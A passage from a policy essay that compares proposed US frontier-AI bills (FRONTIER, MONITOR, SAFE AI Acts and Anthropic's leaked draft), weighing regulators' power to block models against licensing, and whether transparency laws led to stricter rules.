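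The FRONTIER Act's procedure is the most detailed answer so far to the fear of an unchecked regulator. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and a congressional watchdog would report each year on whether the outside evaluators were still independent of the industry.

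The bill also adopts the critics' idea of marginal risk, at least for weapons. A model's help in making a weapon would count only if that help was not already publicly available.

Under one clause, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, not through older powers. If the clause had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the order against Claude Fable 5 was illegal. But the Commerce Department could have replied that it was controlling exports to foreigners, not responding to an imminent catastrophe, so the clause might not have stopped the order.

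The time limits protect companies less than they seem to. Closed models lead open ones by three or four months, so even a mistaken order that lapsed on schedule after 45 days could erase much of a company's advantage. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, an exemption that would stand out most to critics who fear the state more than the companies.

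Anthropic's leaked bill of October had stronger protections for developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. The bill required the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim thinks the bill came from a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it.

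That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the power objection did change Anthropic's proposals, though perhaps more because of the Pentagon's actions than Howard's essay. It also shows the risk of answering the objection too thoroughly, since a regulator that can't act unfairly against a company may also be unable to act in time when the danger is real.

### Whether a power to block is a license

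A licensing law makes the developer wait for an official's approval, while a law that only lets the regulator block models allows the developer to go ahead unless an official objects. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow. If developers submitted 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and the regulator missed its deadline for 30% of them at random, a licensing law would hold about six harmless models a year past the deadline. A law that only lets the regulator block models would hold up no harmless ones, but there would be a 30% chance that the dangerous model came out before the regulator had finished examining it.

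By this test, the MONITOR Act is licensing and its supporters should call it that. The SAFE AI Act comes very close, because a model must meet government standards before anyone uses it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is different, since a developer could normally release a model without asking permission. Amodei's essay is harder to classify. He writes that models should have to be tested, as airplanes are, and an airplane can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it. But Anthropic's framework would require the government to go to court to stop a release, so the aviation comparison suggests a stricter rule than the one Anthropic proposed.

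Even when no law requires government approval, a company may wait for it if it knows the government can punish it in other ways. OpenAI did roughly this in June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's existing approach. On that view, officials already exercise this power informally, and a licensing law could limit it if the law made them publish the grounds for their decisions and let companies appeal.

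### Whether critics were right to expect it

Critics who saw transparency as a step towards licensing were right about where some advocates and legislators would end up. Supporters of disclosure had not presented it as a permanent compromise. Amodei writes that the evidence from transparency was meant to help design stricter laws later, and Anthropic had called for targeted regulation in 2024, before it supported SB 53.

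But the critics were less right about how it would happen, because disclosure laws did not steadily expand into licensing. Amodei's chief example of the new danger was a model his own company had announced, not something a state regulator discovered. The Hugging Face break-in then led lawmakers to revive a shutdown power that state legislators had dropped. Support for the return also came from people who had never been close to the safety movement, including officials in an administration that came to office promising to remove AI rules.

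None of the three federal bills had passed by early December 2026, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which may improve the bills' chances, but Trump could still veto a bill. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. In the meantime, the government could halt a model before most of the new standards and evaluations were in place.
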